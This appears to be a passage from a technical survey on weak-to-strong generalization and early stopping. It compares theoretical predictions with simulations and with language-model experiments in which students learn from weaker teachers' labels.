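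The table compares the formula with the simulated student's average error at the stopping time from their theorem.

| Dimension | Random teachers | Formula is below the simulated average by | Uncertainty in the average (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 15% | ±9% |
| 16 | 32 | 4% | ±3% |
| 28 | 8 | 1% | ±5% |

The formula is too optimistic in 8 dimensions, but the discrepancy shrinks as the dimension grows. The ratio of the student's average error to the square of the teacher's average error can be compared more precisely, because the two errors rise and fall together from one teacher to another. For d = 28, this ratio was 1.067 in the simulations (95% interval 1.065 to 1.069) and 1.066 according to the formulas.

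The simulations also support the split into bias and variance. The error curves for different teachers were indistinguishable before the stopping time and spread apart afterwards, when the student was copying each teacher's random mistakes.

This is good evidence for Gaussian universality in the setting that Oliveira and Paquette tested, because the teachers had real ReLU units. It covers one target degree and one relation between width and dimension. Their theorems also include much wider teachers, such as those with d⁷ units, which are too large to simulate directly. Even in 8 dimensions, such a teacher would have about two million units, and fitting it would mean solving a system of that many equations.

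### Language models trained on weak labels

The same rise and fall appears in language models, although these networks learn their own features and start from pre-trained weights. The clearest case in the 2023 experiments of Burns and colleagues was predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The student trained on the weak labels for one pass. Its accuracy on the true labels usually kept improving if it was only slightly stronger than its teacher, but if it was much stronger, its accuracy often improved at first and began to fall well before the end of the pass.

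To measure how much accuracy this lost, Burns and colleagues also stopped training when accuracy on the true test labels was highest. They call this cheating, since the method is supposed to work without true labels. It may also slightly overstate the benefit of early stopping, because the highest point of a noisy curve is partly due to chance.

| Task | Training on weak labels | Benefit of stopping by true labels |
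|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preferences | one pass, no early stopping | about 5 points of PGR |
| 22 language datasets | up to two passes, stopping by agreement with held-out weak labels | about 10 points of PGR, or 15 compared with the end of training |
| Chess puzzles | five passes, no early stopping | not reported |

Five points is a lot for the preference task, where the student usually closed only about a tenth of the gap.

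The decline occurred within one pass over the data, a setting that resembles population training in the theory. The student saw each example only once, so ordinary overfitting to repeated examples cannot explain the decline. Burns and colleagues conclude that the student was learning to reproduce its teacher's errors on new inputs as well.

Two other findings by Burns and colleagues fit the theory less well. Larger students agreed with their teacher's mistakes less often than smaller ones, even without early stopping, but in the idealised model a wide student eventually copies everything, including the mistakes. Burns and colleagues suggest that pre-trained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models when fine-tuning data are limited. They also found no significant improvement from stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights similar to ridge regression, although a ridge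 penalty was almost as good as early stopping in the worked example.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, followed the decline much further. They trained language models from scratch to match a teacher's predicted probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word), using no labels from the text itself. Their models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. A student larger than its teacher could reach a lower loss than the teacher on real text, but only with limited training. As the training data increased from 8 billion to 512 billion tokens, the student's loss eventually rose again until it matched the teacher's.

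This is the closest parallel to the idealised model, because the student lost the whole gain, not just part of it. Busbridge and colleagues explain the return to the teacher's loss in the same way, but add that this doesn't explain why the student was ever better. Their fitted scaling law doesn't explain it either, since it adds a positive term to the teacher's loss and so always predicts a student worse than its teacher.

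The result is equally consistent with the early-stopping theory and with Zeinalpour and Najafi's theory, in which a shortage of labels protects the student. A student that trains on more tokens receives more labels and trains for longer, so the experiment does not separate the two explanations. One way to separate them would be to train a student to convergence on a small, fixed set of teacher-labelled text and see whether the gain survives.

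More recently, *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) also reported significant overfitting to wrong labels, in three families of language models on two mathematics benchmarks. Removing the wrong labels was not enough, because it could lower the quality of the remaining questions and leave the student weak on hard ones. Early stopping limits how much the student learns from the training data, whereas the paper's method improves the labels and questions in that data. For some models, this method raised the PGR to as much as 100%.

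In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, using both the text and a teacher's predictions as supervision. A teacher with 0.7 billion parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens, improved the student's accuracy on downstream tasks by 1.3% compared with ordinary training. This gain required giving the teacher's predictions a weight of only 0.2, and the student became slightly worse at predicting text of the kind it had trained on. Training on the teacher's predictions alone was generally worse than mixing the two.

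These gains are not weak-to-strong gains in the sense used here, because the student saw the true next tokens and would have been better than this teacher without its help. But the low weight is consistent with the view that a student should only partly follow a weak teacher.

None of these experiments tests whether the teacher's mistakes lie in directions that the student learns slowly, as the theory requires. Accuracy would also rise and then fall if the student first used knowledge from pre-training and later lost it. The experiments cannot test the quadratic limit either, because none of them measures squared error and the fine-tuned students start from pre-trained weights.

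### Choosing a stopping time without true labels

In the idealised model, the best stopping time depends on the target. For a student in 32 dimensions learning a linear target from a teacher with 256 ReLU units, the formulas give a best stopping time near t = 27,000, when the student's error is about 0.0018 and the teacher's is 0.034. If the target is quadratic, a student that stops at this time has learned only 12% of the teacher's quadratic part, so its error is at least 0.78 even with a perfect teacher. Training until t = 1.6 million, which suits a quadratic target, would raise the student's error on the linear target to about 0.026, and it would lose most of its gain over the teacher.

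Someone who does not know the target's degree therefore has to find the stopping time some other way. In the idealised model, held-out weak labels cannot replace true ones for this purpose, because the student's disagreement with its teacher keeps falling throughout training. For ordinary label noise, however, *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (Toner, 2024) shows that accuracy on a noisy validation set is often enough to find a nearly optimal stopping time.

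The results of Burns and colleagues on the language datasets lie between these two cases. Stopping by held-out weak labels gained roughly 5 points, where stopping by true labels would have gained 15. They had more success adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when these contradict the weak labels. For students much stronger than their teachers, this term reduced the advantage of stopping by true labels over stopping by weak labels from 15 points to about 5, so stopping at the wrong time did less harm.

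The Label Wave method, introduced in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025), needs no validation labels. It tracks how much a model's predictions on its training examples change during training. Yuan and colleagues observed that these changes are usually smallest just before the model starts to fit wrong labels too closely, so the method stops training at that point. Their experiments concern noisy labels, not the errors of a teacher.

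A similar indicator exists in the idealised model if the eigenvalue gap is large. In the worked example with 1,000 teacher units, the student's predictions change quickly while it learns the signal, then about 3,000 times more slowly. The slow phase begins at about t = 8, when the student starts to change mainly in the noise directions. Stopping then needs no true labels and gives an error of 0.0101, compared with the best possible 0.0100.

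The slowdown shows that the student has finished learning one group of directions, but not whether the target lies entirely within that group. With ReLU units and a quadratic target, the student also slows down after learning the linear functions, and a trainer who stopped then would miss the target. The rule works if the trainer already knows how complex the target is. Otherwise, a few true labels would help a great deal, because the range of good stopping times is wide and the trainer only has to tell one phase of training from the next.
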